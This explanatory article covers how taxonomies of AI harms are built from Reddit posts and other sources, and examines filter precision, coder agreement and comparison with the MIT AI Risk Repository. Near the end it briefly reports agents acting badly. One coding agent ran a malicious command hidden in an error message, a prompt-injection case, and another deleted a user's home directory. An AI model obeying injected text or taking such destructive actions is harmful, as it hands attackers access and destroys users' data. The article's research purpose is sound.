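# Finding out what a society considers harmful from AI by mining forums, news and complaints

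## Why the source of a list of AI harms matters

A harm taxonomy for artificial intelligence (AI) sorts the ways AI systems hurt people into broad categories, such as privacy, and narrower ones within them, such as leaked personal data. Dozens of these taxonomies exist, and companies, regulators and auditors work from them. Most are expert lists, drawn from academic literature, law or specialists' judgement. A mined list is drawn from what people have already written in forums, news reports and complaints, and the result differs from an expert list.

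An AI harm is a setback to someone's interests, safety, rights or wellbeing that has happened through an AI system. An AI risk is the chance that such a setback will happen. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but counts serious fear as a setback too. By this definition, someone who lies awake because a chatbot company might leak their confessions has already been harmed, even if no leak ever happens. *Sociotechnical Harms* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) defines harms as "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world, which puts the focus on the person affected rather than the malfunction. Usage of "risk" is less settled. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology includes the size of the damage in its definition, so a risk grows with both the probability of an event and its consequences.

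To see what people do with such a list, take a scenario that Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, adapted from a reported incident. A bored user asks a chatbot for fun places nearby, and the reply contains an address along with the name, email address and phone number of a real person. A company with "leaks of personal data" on its list can act on this in several places:

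- The model's written rules can include a sentence that forbids giving out a private person's contact details.
- A safety classifier, a separate program that checks messages on their way in and out, can block the reply.
- A test suite can hold a few hundred prompts that try to draw such details out, and engineers can count how often the model supplies them.
- The risk register, the company's table of things that could go wrong, can have a row for the leak, with an estimate of its likelihood and the name of whoever has to deal with it.

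A harm missing from the list will probably get none of these. Shelby and colleagues argue that taxonomies draw attention to some issues over others and so shape what practitioners do.

### How experts make a list

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland maintain the best-known expert list, the MIT AI Risk Repository. They released the first version in August 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) explain in *The AI Risk Repository* that they built it by gathering and merging classifications other people had published, rather than by starting from things that had gone wrong in the world.

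In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven servers for unpublished manuscripts. With references and experts' suggestions added, this gave 17,288 records. Two reviewers screened titles and abstracts using software that learned from their decisions and moved promising records forward. They stopped after 7,945 records, when the last 50 had contained nothing relevant and other conditions had been met. They kept 43 of 91 full texts. Later suggestions from experts added 31 more documents. The team extracted 1,725 risks from the resulting 74 documents, keeping as close as possible to the original wording.

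To sort the risks, the team started with a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind. (A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text.) The team assigned as many risks as it could to the taxonomy's six areas. Some did not fit, including security holes in AI systems and races between developers. The team changed the taxonomy to make room for them, sorted again, and repeated this until every relevant risk had a place. The result has seven domains and 24 subdomains. The domain "human-computer interaction", for instance, contains "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency and autonomy".

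Merging frameworks broadens coverage. The original frameworks covered 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and one covered only a single subdomain, so a company that relied on any one framework would probably have missed many of them. Slattery and colleagues recommend using the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews and the individual risks for writing test scenarios. On the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *About Us* page, the head of AI at the governance company Credo AI describes the repository as a structured starting point for the firm's own risk taxonomy.

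The main criticism is that the repository includes a harm only after someone has written it into a published framework, and that the team left out documents in languages other than English and frameworks about a single sector or place. Shelby and colleagues, who built their own taxonomy from 172 works, concede that scholarship may fail to recognise many types of harm, that affected people may describe harms differently from scholars, and that the literature they read leans towards Eurocentric worldviews. Rowe and colleagues likewise argue that expert lists may not capture harms as the users who experience them would describe them.

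They also object that expert lists are slow. The repository's maintainers review new documents twice a year, and between March and December 2025 they accepted 9 of the 78 suggestions they received. A new kind of harm can therefore be added only after it appears in a framework and the maintainers do their next review, while companies change their products every few weeks. The objection applies more to the list's details than to its 24 headings, which are broad enough to cover most new cases, although a new harm under an old, broad heading is easy to overlook.

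*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) provides some measurement of the gap between experts' lists and actual events. It compares three collections: the repository as it then stood, with 967 risks; the risks that developers mention in the documentation of models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site; and 869 cases in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers compile from media reports.

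| Category | Share of recorded incidents | Share of researchers' risks | Share of developers' risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 6% | 10% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 4% | 18% | under 2% |

Rao and colleagues see blind spots in the first two rows and foresight in the last, because slow, diffuse harms seldom make the news. The gap between researchers and incidents is uncertain because human coders sorted the researchers' risks and a language model sorted the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tried the model on the researchers' risks, it put 32 under malicious use and 26 under misinformation that the human coders had put elsewhere. Each figure is about 3% of the repository, so the difference in sorting could account for part of the five-point gap in malicious use. The developers' 4% is too low to be explained this way. Rao and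 colleagues also note that their comparison omits the views of end users and affected communities.

Mined lists are meant to fill that gap, and they draw on three kinds of source. In forums such as Reddit, people describe in their own words what an AI system did to them or what they fear it will do. News reports supply material for incident databases, which are public catalogues of cases in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. People also send complaints and product reviews to companies, app stores or regulators, often because they want a problem fixed.

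### Occurrence, seriousness and what a model should avoid

People use lists of AI harms to find out which harms occur, which ones people consider serious, and which ones developers should make a model avoid. They easily confuse these three questions.

Mined text most directly shows which harms occur. If a thousand people independently report that a chatbot invented a legal citation, then chatbots do invent them. The reports don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many users had the same experience and wrote nothing. Some harms also go unreported because their victims don't notice them. Li and colleagues surveyed 960 people in the United States and found wide awareness of failures that show in a model's output, such as invented facts. Participants were often unaware of failures earlier in the process, such as in how developers collect and use data. The absence of a harm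 from a forum is therefore weak evidence that the harm is rare.

The seriousness of a harm needs separate evidence, even when experts are judging. Slattery and colleagues state that their repository captures neither the likelihood nor the severity of a risk. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) supplied both by putting the repository's 24 subdomains to 272 experts in a Delphi study, in which participants rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. The experts rated expected severity over five years highest for dangerous capabilities of AI systems, competitive dynamics between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. These five averaged between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, so their order means little.

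The wording of the question mattered more. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th when the experts picked the three risks that concerned them most, but 20th when they rated severity. Saeri and colleagues offer two explanations. All the experts answered the question about concern but rated severity only in fields they knew, so vivid risks from outside a person's field may have weighed more in the answers about concern. Alternatively, the experts may have cared about something that the severity scale did not measure.

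The number of posts about a harm is an even poorer guide, because it mixes how common the harm is with how strongly people feel about it and how easily they can put it into words. *AI Harmonics* (2025) follows the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development in listing severity as a separate dimension from others such as scope, geographic scale and tangibility. ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and post counts don't cleanly measure either. Hardly anyone can post from experience about mass casualties from an AI-designed weapon, which is near the top of the experts' ranking. Mined text can still show that a harm the experts rate low matters a great deal to the people it affects, but it cannot show how that harm should rank against mass casualties from such a weapon.

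Deciding what a model should avoid is partly a question of values, which no amount of text can settle alone. The categories that Rowe and colleagues drew from Reddit include both severe mental health crises in which AI played a part and excessive censorship by automated moderation. A stricter rule would help users who suffer because a system permits too much, at the expense of those who suffer because it permits too little, and counting the posts on each side does not show where to set it. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) reviews earlier research that found substantial disagreement about how AI should behave, in tasks from judging toxic language to driving cars, partly because the tasks were subjective and partly because the ethical stakes were unclear.

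Some harms would not be prevented by any rule for the model. If people grieve because a company has withdrawn the chatbot they confided in, the remedy has to come from the company, which could give notice or let them keep their conversations. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their method "does not prescribe a solution". Deliberative polls, citizens' assemblies and publicly written constitutions (sets of principles for training a model) address values more directly, because participants have to weigh one harm against another.

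### Precision, recall and agreement between coders

Most forum posts, news articles and complaints have nothing to do with AI harm, so building a list from them starts with a filter that selects the relevant items. The filter is often a language model with written instructions. Its precision is the share of selected items that are relevant, and its recall is the share of all relevant items that it selects.

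Rowe and colleagues tested their Reddit filter on 100 posts, 50 that it had flagged as describing an AI harm and 50 that it had passed over. Their published scores correspond to these counts:

| | Describes an AI harm | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged it | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Filter passed over it | 1 | 49 | 50 |

Precision is 35 out of 50, or 0.70, and recall is 35 out of 36, or 0.97. Raising one usually lowers the other, because a looser filter misses fewer relevant posts but lets in more irrelevant ones. Rowe and colleagues deliberately chose a loose filter because a later step can remove false alarms but can't recover posts the filter has dropped.

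The recall figure can't be applied directly to the full collection, because half the posts in the sample were flagged, while the filter flagged only about 575,000 of the 5.7 million Reddit posts. If 1 in 50 of the remaining 5.1 million describes a harm, the filter missed roughly 100,000 such posts and correctly caught roughly 400,000, so recall over the whole collection is about 0.80. This estimate depends on a single missed post in the sample. If there had been three, it would be about 0.57.

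Both scores also depend on someone knowing which posts truly belong. Two researchers checked the 100 posts separately and agreed on 90. Raw agreement flatters coders, because two people who label at random will often coincide. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the coders' actual agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. About 36 of the 100 posts described a harm. Two coders who each gave that label to a random 36% of posts would agree on about 54% of them (0.36² + 0.64² = 0.54), so kappa is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.78. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

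The coders then discussed the 10 posts on which they differed and agreed on a label for each. The filter's precision of 0.70 is measured against those agreed labels, and another pair of coders might have labelled some posts differently. Expert lists have the same weakness, and there is less data on how large it is. In a trial round for the MIT repository, the two reviewers agreed on whether to include 21 of 23 records. But only one person assigned each risk to its subdomain, and Slattery and colleagues have not tested how often an outsider would choose the same one.

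## How forum posts are turned into a list of harms

The Reddit filter is the first stage of a process that Rowe and colleagues published in October 2026. The process turns 5.7 million posts into a harm taxonomy of 12 categories and 47 subcategories. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, a cheap language model from Google, does nearly all the reading and sorting. The researchers define what counts as a harm, write the prompts for each step and check samples of the results. This took 10.7 million calls to the model and cost $3,515, about three quarters of which went to the filter.

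| Step | Input | Output | Check by two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 5,754,505 posts | 574,761 posts | 100 posts: precision 0.70, recall 0.97 |
| Codebook | 574,761 posts | Six features per post | 94 answers: 86.4% correct on average |
| Summary | 574,761 posts | One summary per post | 100 summaries: 93% factual, 96% complete |
| Concepts | Summaries | 1.6 million phrases, merged into 43,000 | None listed |
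| Taxonomy | The 20,000 most common concepts | 12 categories, 47 subcategories | Comparison with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository |
| Assignment | Full posts | One or more labels per post | 60 posts: 89.2% of labels correct |

### Choosing the posts

Rowe and colleagues collected posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 from 1,000 subreddits, which are Reddit communities that each have their own topic. They began with a seed list of 90 subreddits and used posts from May and June 2026 to choose the full set. The seeds include forums about AI products (r/chatgpt), advice forums (r/legaladvice), forums for owners of home security cameras (r/wyzecam) and forums for people who label training data for pay (r/outlier_ai). Several seem to exist mainly for criticism, such as r/chatGPTcomplaints, r/antiAI and r/aifails. Starting from forums for nurses or teachers would probably have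 produced a somewhat different list.

Choosing communities by their posts in the last two months favours harms that were current then. A subreddit that was busy in early 2025 but nearly silent by May 2026 was less likely to be chosen. Some of the growth in complaints over the 18 months could therefore come from how the researchers picked subreddits.

They also left out short posts and all comments. Thomas, Matthews and colleagues (2026), who include three of the same authors, describe a similar process in *Understanding Help Seeking for Digital Privacy, Safety, and Security on Reddit*, and their figures give an idea of the effect. They dropped posts of fewer than 100 characters, which made up 23% of more than two billion posts. They omitted comments because their crawler visits threads only occasionally and could not collect them all. Without comments, a complaint counts once whether 300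 people reply that they have the same problem or the replies show that it is mistaken.

### What the filter lets through

Rowe and colleagues count serious fear as a harm, so a post about something that hasn't happened qualifies if its author is seriously distressed by the prospect, but not if the author is calmly speculating. The subcategory for exposure of personal information contains about 36,000 posts, but many of them describe a fear that private chats will become public, so the figure is not a count of leaks.

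Rowe and colleagues say that two of the taxonomy's 12 categories, technical glitches and user frustration, are there because the filter's prompt was loose. The user frustration label appears on 45% of the posts, often alongside another label. A stricter prompt would have removed many of the complaints about subscription prices and slow replies, and the list would look more like one written by experts.

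Thomas and colleagues faced the same trade-off but resolved it differently. They were looking for posts that ask for help with digital privacy, safety or security. A filter that used only a prompt reached 68.1% precision, which they judged too noisy for accurate measurement. They then fine-tuned the model, training it further on this one task, using 1,500 of the 2,000 posts they had labelled by hand. On 300 posts they had held back, precision rose to 88.3% and recall stayed at 93.3%.

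Rowe and colleagues accepted about the same precision that Thomas and colleagues had rejected, and relied on later steps to remove the false alarms. Their figures suggest that those steps removed few of them. At a precision of 0.70, about 172,000 of the kept posts don't describe an AI harm. The margin of error is wide for a sample of 50, but even at its favourable end there would be about 100,000 such posts. Yet only 21,629 posts ended up in the category "Other". Most of the remaining false alarms probably went into subcategories broad enough to include them. The largest of the 47 subcategories, with 99,458 posts, is for "low-severity annoyances and minor inconveniences".

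### How much the filter missed

The recall estimate of about 0.80 for the whole collection was calculated from counts published by Rowe and colleagues, who did not report it themselves. It depends on the single missed post among the 50 rejected posts they checked. If those 50 were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of rejected posts that were harm posts runs from 0.05% to 10.6%. The filter could therefore have missed anywhere from fewer than 3,000 harm posts to more than 500,000, which puts recall between 0.99 and 0.42. Uncertainty in the precision of 0.70 widens this range slightly.

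Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of rejected items may contain no relevant ones, making recall look perfect when it isn't. This nearly happened here. If 2% of all the rejected posts were relevant, a sample of 50 had a 36% chance of containing none of them, and the published recall would have been 1.00.

A larger sample would have narrowed the range considerably. If the researchers had checked 1,000 rejected posts and found 20 that belonged, the estimate would still be 0.80, but the range would be 0.72 to 0.86. Thomas and colleagues considered it infeasible to review enough rejected posts by hand. That is plausible in their case, because by their estimates only about 1 in 400 rejected posts was a miss, so a sample of 1,000 would have turned up two or three. Misses probably make up a larger share of the posts that the filter for AI harms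 rejects, which makes them easier to count.

When a filter misses many harm posts, the counts suffer more than the list of harms. *FOMO* (2021) examines a similar problem for lawyers who search large collections of documents for evidence. If a search has found 100,000 relevant documents and a topic appears in none of them, the topic is probably rarer than 1 in 33,000. The chance that such a topic exists and is among the missed documents is about 3.6% when the search finds 70% of the relevant documents, and 4.3% when it finds 60%. By this reasoning, even a filter that misses 40% of harm posts should seldom miss a whole kind of harm.

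The calculation assumes that a topic is as common among the missed documents as among the found ones. This is false if the filter misses some topics more often than others. For example, people rejected for a loan or a job interview by an automated system often don't know that AI was involved, so their posts may never mention it. A filter that looks for AI harms would then miss nearly all of those posts.

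### Features and summaries

For each post that passed the filter, the model filled in a codebook, which is a form with set questions. It covers six features:

- who suffered the harm
- who was using the AI tool
- what the author of the post wanted
- how severe the author felt the harm to be
- which AI capability caused it
- which type of data was involved

Researchers can use these features to break down the collection, which shows, for example, that over 70% of the posts concern a harm to the author. However, two researchers checked only 8 to 26 of the model's answers per feature. The model did worst at identifying who was using the tool, getting 8 of 12 right. It got all 8 severity answers right, but a model that is wrong one time in five would also do that about 17% of the time.

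The model then summarized each post. Rowe and colleagues built the taxonomy from these summaries, so anything a summary leaves out cannot influence the categories. The summaries are short. According to the published token counts, the next step took in about 123 tokens (words or pieces of words) per post, or under 100 words, including the instructions.

The two researchers found 93 of 100 summaries factual and 96 complete. Before discussing completeness, they had agreed on 93 of the 100, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.19. The published scores are only possible if one researcher marked three summaries as incomplete, the other marked six, and both marked just one of the same summaries. Kappa is low because two people placing so few marks at random would agree on about 91 summaries.

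Rowe and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.92 for the same data. AC1 uses a low estimate of chance agreement when nearly all answers are the same. For this sample the estimate is 9%, compared with 91% for kappa. The high AC1 is reasonable evidence that most summaries are good enough. The low kappa suggests that the two researchers differed on what an incomplete summary looks like, so the 96% could easily have been a few points higher or lower with other people.

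### From phrases to categories

To build the taxonomy, the model first reduced each summary to a few short phrases that name what went wrong, such as "API token leaks" or "sycophancy and excessive agreement". Rowe and colleagues call these phrases concepts. They report an average of 4.89 concepts per post and 1.6 million in total, but 4.89 concepts for each of 575,000 posts would make 2.8 million. The lower total matches a separate run on 12 months of data, with 326,745 posts, which they list among their costs. They may have taken the total from that run or removed exact duplicates first.

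The model then merged concepts that meant the same thing, working through them 200 at a time. The researchers repeated this twice, which left 43,000 concepts. Merging in batches can miss duplicates, because two phrasings of one complaint can merge only if they land in the same batch. *TaxCE* (Mukku, Nanda and Pyati, 2026), which builds taxonomies of customer feedback in a similar way, first groups concepts by similarity so that likely duplicates are in the same batch. Without merging, *TaxCE*'s score for how distinct the final topics are from one another fell from 85.8 to 71.4 out of 100, while coverage rose by only 1.3 points.

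Next, Rowe and colleagues ranked the merged concepts by how many posts they appeared in and kept the top 20,000. More than half of the merged concepts, all of them rare, never reached the final prompt. Rowe and colleagues recommend the method for spotting emerging harms, but a new harm is rare at first and so could be dropped. They could reduce this problem by running the process only on recent posts, where a new harm would make up a larger share.

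The final prompt contained all 20,000 concepts and instructions to produce a "granular, comprehensive and actionable" two-level hierarchy. Each category had to have two to eight subcategories. Each subcategory needed a definition that covered the mechanism behind the harm, its impact on the user and how the subcategory differed from neighbouring ones.

These instructions shape the list in ways that have little to do with what Reddit users wrote. The word "actionable" favours harms that somebody, most likely the developer, could address. The prompt also requires a mechanism, which it explains as a technical failure or triggering condition, so every harm gets a cause even if the posters didn't name one. For example, the definition of factual hallucinations attributes them to "probabilistic gap-filling in large language models". Few people who complain about an invented citation would offer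 that diagnosis, so the model probably supplied it from its training.

The shape of the hierarchy also seems to come from the model rather than the posts. The prompt allowed two to eight subcategories per category, but 11 of the 12 categories have exactly four and the other has three, which is more uniform than people's complaints about AI are likely to be.

A team of human analysts might have categorized the harms differently. Rowe and colleagues concede that they can't tell how, because no such team has analyzed the same posts. *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* (2026) includes one small comparison on other data, in which a human analyst sorted the material into 19 themes and a language model produced 10, several of them very large. This may be because the model processed items in sequence and tended to put new ones into existing themes. The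 Reddit taxonomy came from a single prompt, so that particular problem shouldn't arise, but a model may still merge things that a person would keep separate.

The researchers tested the finished taxonomy by comparing it with the MIT repository. They judged that it fully covers 13 of the repository's 24 subdomains and partly covers 8. The two coders had agreed on 21 of the 24 before discussion. Some of the partial matches are generous. For example, they counted the repository's subdomain for competitive dynamics as partly covered because the Reddit list has a subcategory on misleading claims and hype by AI vendors. The comparison can show whether the list covers the areas that experts have written about, but not whether its 47 subcategories are a good way to divide up what people posted.

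### Sorting the posts into the categories

In the last step, the model returned to the full text of each post. It checked the subcategories one by one and assigned those that described a core aspect of the post. A post could receive several subcategories, but each required at least 70% certainty from the model.

To check the labels, two researchers reviewed 60 posts chosen to cover every category and subcategory. The posts had 129 labels in total. Each researcher marked whether all, some or none of a post's labels were right, and they agreed on 43 of the 60 posts (71.7%). After discussion, they accepted 115 of the 129 labels, a precision of 89.2%, and every post had at least one correct label.

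The taxonomy has 59 possible labels, so the sample holds about two examples of each. That is enough to estimate an overall average but not to tell which subcategories are unreliable. The researchers checked whether the labels the model assigned were right (precision) but did not estimate how many it missed, so the count for any category may be too low by an unknown amount. They also saw the model's labels first, so they may have accepted some they would not have chosen themselves.

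Rowe and colleagues attribute the modest human agreement to ambiguous posts and the unclear boundaries of AI harms. Overlapping definitions must also contribute. "Unexpected billing spikes" comes under financial harm and "subscription and paywall friction" under user frustration, yet both definitions mention unexpected charges. A complaint about losing a favourite chatbot model to an update could fit under software update breakage, unilateral service changes or grief over an AI companion.

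Other automatically built taxonomies have the same difficulty. Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?*, 2026) used two automated methods and five language models to rebuild eight taxonomies that software researchers had made by hand. The automated versions recovered 77% to 90% of the human categories, by a measure that allows for different wording. But when several language models independently sorted items into the automated categories, agreement was only 0.49 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, and it tended to be worse for narrower categories. The broad Reddit categories are therefore probably more reliable than the 47 subcategories, although the subcategories are what makes the list new.

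The advantage of automation is speed. Nakashima and colleagues mention a human team that spent 328 hours building two taxonomies from 687 items, while the automated methods took minutes to hours. At the human team's pace, reading 575,000 posts would be impractical.

### Topic models

Before language models could do this work, researchers used topic models, statistical programs that look for words that tend to occur together. Xu, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *The public attitude towards ChatGPT on reddit*, took this approach to Reddit posts about ChatGPT. *Combining Language and Topic Models for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) describes two common kinds:

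- Latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA) treats each post as a bag of words and ignores their order. The analyst sets the number of topics in advance. The program assigns every word to a topic at random and then works towards a mix of topics for each post and a set of likely words for each topic.
- BERTopic uses a language model to turn each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It groups posts with similar numbers and picks out the words that are unusually frequent in each group.

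Both produce lists of words. If a topic consists of "account", "banned", "appeal" and "support", a person still has to decide whether it is a harm, what to call it and what it covers. *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023) compares this to reading tea leaves, and instead has a language model propose and describe the topics. On Wikipedia articles that people had already categorised, the model's topics scored 0.74 out of 1 for agreement with the human categories, compared with 0.64 for the best competing method.

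Mukku and colleagues found a larger gap on product reviews, consumer complaints and technical support questions. They extracted statements from each collection and measured how many were close in meaning to at least one topic. LDA covered 29% to 34% of the statements, BERTopic 41% to 47%, and their own system, TaxCE, over 76% in every collection. The test favours TaxCE, because its own first step extracted the statements and because the other two methods produce bare lists of words, which rarely resemble sentences. Human ratings are better evidence, and three people rated TaxCE's taxonomies 4.4 out of 5 for quality and BERTopic's 2.8.

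Language models are also less consistent. *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work that found no method was best overall, because people prefer the output of language models but the models lack stability and sometimes invent things. Rowe and colleagues used settings meant to make the model give the same answer every time. This makes a run easier to repeat, but it doesn't show whether another model or a reworded prompt would have produced the same 12 categories, which they leave to future work.

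Rowe and colleagues also decided against existing language-model methods that work from samples. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) describes one of these, TnT-LLM, one of the two methods that Nakashima and colleagues tested. TnT-LLM summarises a sample of documents, drafts a taxonomy from a first small batch and revises it with each further batch. A harm that is rare in the collection may never enter the sample. Rowe and colleagues avoid this by extracting concepts from every post that passes the filter, but they lose part of this benefit when they cut the list of concepts to 20,000.

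### QuaLLM

Rao, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *QuaLLM*, left more of the decisions to people. They studied two subreddits for Uber and Lyft drivers from 2019 to 2022, and included the comments, which came to 1,392,776 on 65,377 posts. Their method uses four prompts:

1. The model extracts concerns from a group of posts and comments, with a quotation for each.
2. It sorts the concerns into a handful of themes that the researchers have set, drawing on earlier research, interviews or experts as well as on the first results.
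3. It groups the concerns within each theme into sub-themes.
4. It counts how many concerns belong to each sub-theme.

The model extracted 58,728 concerns. To test this first step, two researchers read 125 posts with all their 2,511 comments and wrote their own list of concerns. The model had found 78% of the concerns on their list, but only 55% of the model's concerns were on it. Most of the rest were real complaints unrelated to AI or algorithms, and the second step moved most of these into "Other". The researchers checked 100 concerns after that step and found that the model had put 74 under the right theme.

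These scores look worse than those for the Reddit summaries, but the test was harder. Rao, Agarwal and colleagues compared the model's output with what people had found by reading whole discussions. Rowe and colleagues checked whether a summary was faithful to a single post, which gives little evidence of whether the whole process finds what a careful reader would.

Rao, Agarwal and colleagues set the themes by hand, so they could choose headings that meant something to the regulators they hoped to inform. This makes the result easier to use, but the headings also determine which complaints stand out. The four themes are transparency; predictability and worker agency; safety and time; and fairness. Drivers complained a good deal about low pay, but none of the themes is about pay, so those complaints are scattered over at least three of them.

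## What forum posts reveal and what they leave out

Rowe and colleagues' Reddit taxonomy puts complaints about pay in a subcategory for unfair treatment of gig workers by algorithms, which has 34,023 posts. In one, a worker accepted an order at 2.45pm, but the app gave 2.43pm as the pick-up time and then lowered the worker's punctuality score. Such posts make up about half of the category on algorithmic bias. Discrimination against demographic groups has 5,546 posts in the Reddit taxonomy, though the MIT repository devotes two subdomains to it.

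### Comparison with the MIT repository

The Reddit list at least partly covers every subdomain in the repository except centralisation of power, environmental harm, and the welfare and rights of AI systems. Some of the partial matches have large gaps. For example, the list includes cyberattacks but not weapons development. Of the five subdomains that experts in the Delphi study rated most severe, the list fully covers only false information.

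Rowe and colleagues also list harms that they say the repository lacks, including pay algorithms for gig workers, training on people's data without their consent, the burden of premature AI adoption at work, and grief over discontinued AI companions. The first two claims are weaker because their own comparison table places gig work under unequal performance and rising inequality, and training consent under the devaluation of human effort. Both are finer divisions of areas that experts had already identified. The table has no counterpart for grief.

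Premature adoption is also missing from the 47 subcategories. Rowe and colleagues found it by reading samples of posts about vendor hype and low-quality AI content. Employees described managers who ordered them to use AI but didn't know its limits, and colleagues whose AI output they had to check carefully. The model that built the taxonomy had not separated this complaint from complaints about misleading advertising.

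The finer divisions are still useful to a developer. The repository has one subdomain for breaches of privacy, while the Reddit list has four subcategories. One person used a chatbot as a therapist, then deleted the account but was still terrified that the conversations would leak. Another saw a coding tool reveal passwords and internal addresses that seemed to come from a stranger's project. A third watched a junior colleague paste more than 200 customer records into a chatbot. The fear of a leak calls for a clear deletion policy, the revealed passwords for strict separation between users, and the pasted records for controls at the employer.

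### The most common complaints

| Category | Share of posts | Largest subcategory |
|---|---|---|
| User frustration | 45% | Minor annoyances |
| Fabrications and inaccuracies | 16% | Ignoring instructions |
| Psychological distress | 14% | Anxiety about AI |
| Technical failures | 14% | Bugs and crashes |
| Platform rules and moderation | 14% | Blocking of harmless content |
| Privacy | 13% | Exposure of personal information |
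| Algorithmic bias and unfairness | 12% | Treatment of gig workers |
| Financial harm | 11% | Job loss |
| AI agents and devices | 9% | Faulty smart devices |
| Misleading content | 8% | Deepfakes |
| Cybersecurity | 2% | Attacks through prompts |
| Copyright and creative work | 2% | Imitation of artists' styles |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post can have several labels. Some category names can also mislead. Half of the posts on psychological distress concern anxiety about AI, and only 5,393 concern severe mental health crises. The category for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) includes posts about robot vacuum cleaners and self-driving cars, and fewer than 20,000 of its 50,670 posts are about runaway agents or failed use of software tools.

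Practical complaints also outnumber personal ones in communities about romance with AI companions. *Technically Love* (2026) covers 3,292 Reddit posts on the subject. Of these, 31% are about technical issues, 26% about platform rules, and 17% about users' behaviour and its personal consequences, such as attachment and addiction. People use these forums partly as a help desk, so a count of posts gives a lot of weight to problems that another user might know how to fix.

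Forums are weaker evidence on severe psychological harm. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) draws on 185 survey reports, 40.5% of which mention loss of insight, meaning the person no longer recognised that something was wrong. Someone in that state has little reason to complain about the chatbot. Among the 102 cases with delusions, the most common theme was that the AI was conscious, and someone who believes this may post about it as good news.

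Even when people do describe such problems, analysts can't diagnose them from a post. *Frictionless Love* (2026), which draws on 248,830 posts from seven companion communities, therefore calls its signs of addiction "inferred". The same caution applies to the 19,100 posts that Rowe and colleagues place under addiction, dependency and over-reliance.

### Why society-wide harms are missing

Rowe and colleagues found some posts on the missing subdomains, but too few to justify a subcategory. They attribute this to Reddit's focus on individual, everyday experience. Their filter probably contributed too, because it admitted hypothetical harms only when the poster was distressed. It also excluded posts that didn't explicitly mention an AI tool or that only made generic complaints about corporate policies.

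A calm post arguing that a few companies will control AI fails the first of these tests and could easily fail the others. A frightened post on the same subject may pass, but it fits best under "AI-induced anxiety and existential distress", which covers fears about the economy and about AI as an existential threat. A risk to society then appears in the list as one person's state of mind. This also inflates the category for psychological distress, because hypothetical harms were included only if the post expressed distress.

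Over 70% of the posts concern a harm to the author, but this figure isn't conclusive because the filter had removed most discussion of hypothetical harms before the model identified the victims. A better test would be to run the filter without the distress condition on a sample of the same posts and count how many more posts about power or the environment get through.

Some of the gap would probably remain, because few people can trace a hotter summer or a less competitive market to a particular AI system. Job loss is also a society-wide harm, yet 24,336 posts are about it, presumably because each person who loses work can describe their own experience.

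### The rise of posts about AI agents

The number of harm posts rose throughout the 18 months. Posts about the privacy and security risks of agents rose steeply in early 2026, in number and as a share of all harm posts. Rowe and colleagues link this to the spread of agents such as OpenClaw and of tools that let Claude, Anthropic's language model, operate a user's computer. One user found that an agent had deleted their home directory. In another case, a coding agent tried to fix an error by running a malicious command hidden in the error message, which gave a hacker access to the computer.

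Some of this growth could come from choosing communities by their share of harm posts in May and June 2026. Suppose there are 2,000 equally busy communities, and in any two months a random half of them devote 20% of their posts to AI harm and the rest 10%. The 1,000 with the highest share in May and June 2026 will average 20% in those months but 15% in every earlier two-month period. A chart of these communities would show a rise of a third, even though the share across all 2,000 stayed at 15%.

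Real communities keep their subjects for longer than that, so the distortion would be more gradual and perhaps smaller. Measuring agent posts as a share of all harm posts corrects for general growth in complaints, but not for having chosen forums devoted to whatever was new in mid-2026. Selection probably doesn't explain the whole rise in agent posts, though, because the rise began before May and coincided with new products. Choosing communities from posts across the whole 18 months would give a more reliable estimate of how large the rise was.

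Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) offer a partial check in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts over the same 18 months from eight subreddits, chosen because people there discuss agents. They looked for cases where an agent handled a task in a way the user didn't expect, and excluded outages and plain lack of ability.

The researchers read posts until they had 15 failures from each subreddit, then drafted categories from those 120 failures. They used a language model to search increasingly large samples for kinds of failure they had missed, which added six categories, for a total of 23. Their classifier favored precision (0.95) over recall (0.66), the opposite of the trade-off that Rowe and colleagues made. It found failures in 4,367 posts.

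The share of reported failures that involved not following instructions or an agreed plan fell from 31% to 21% over the period. The share that involved managing time and resources poorly, such as running on without progress, rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points a month. Mittal and colleagues suggest that models had become better at following instructions, so users gave them longer tasks with more room for waste. Because these figures are shares of all reported failures, they show that the mix of complaints about agents changed, but not whether the number grew.

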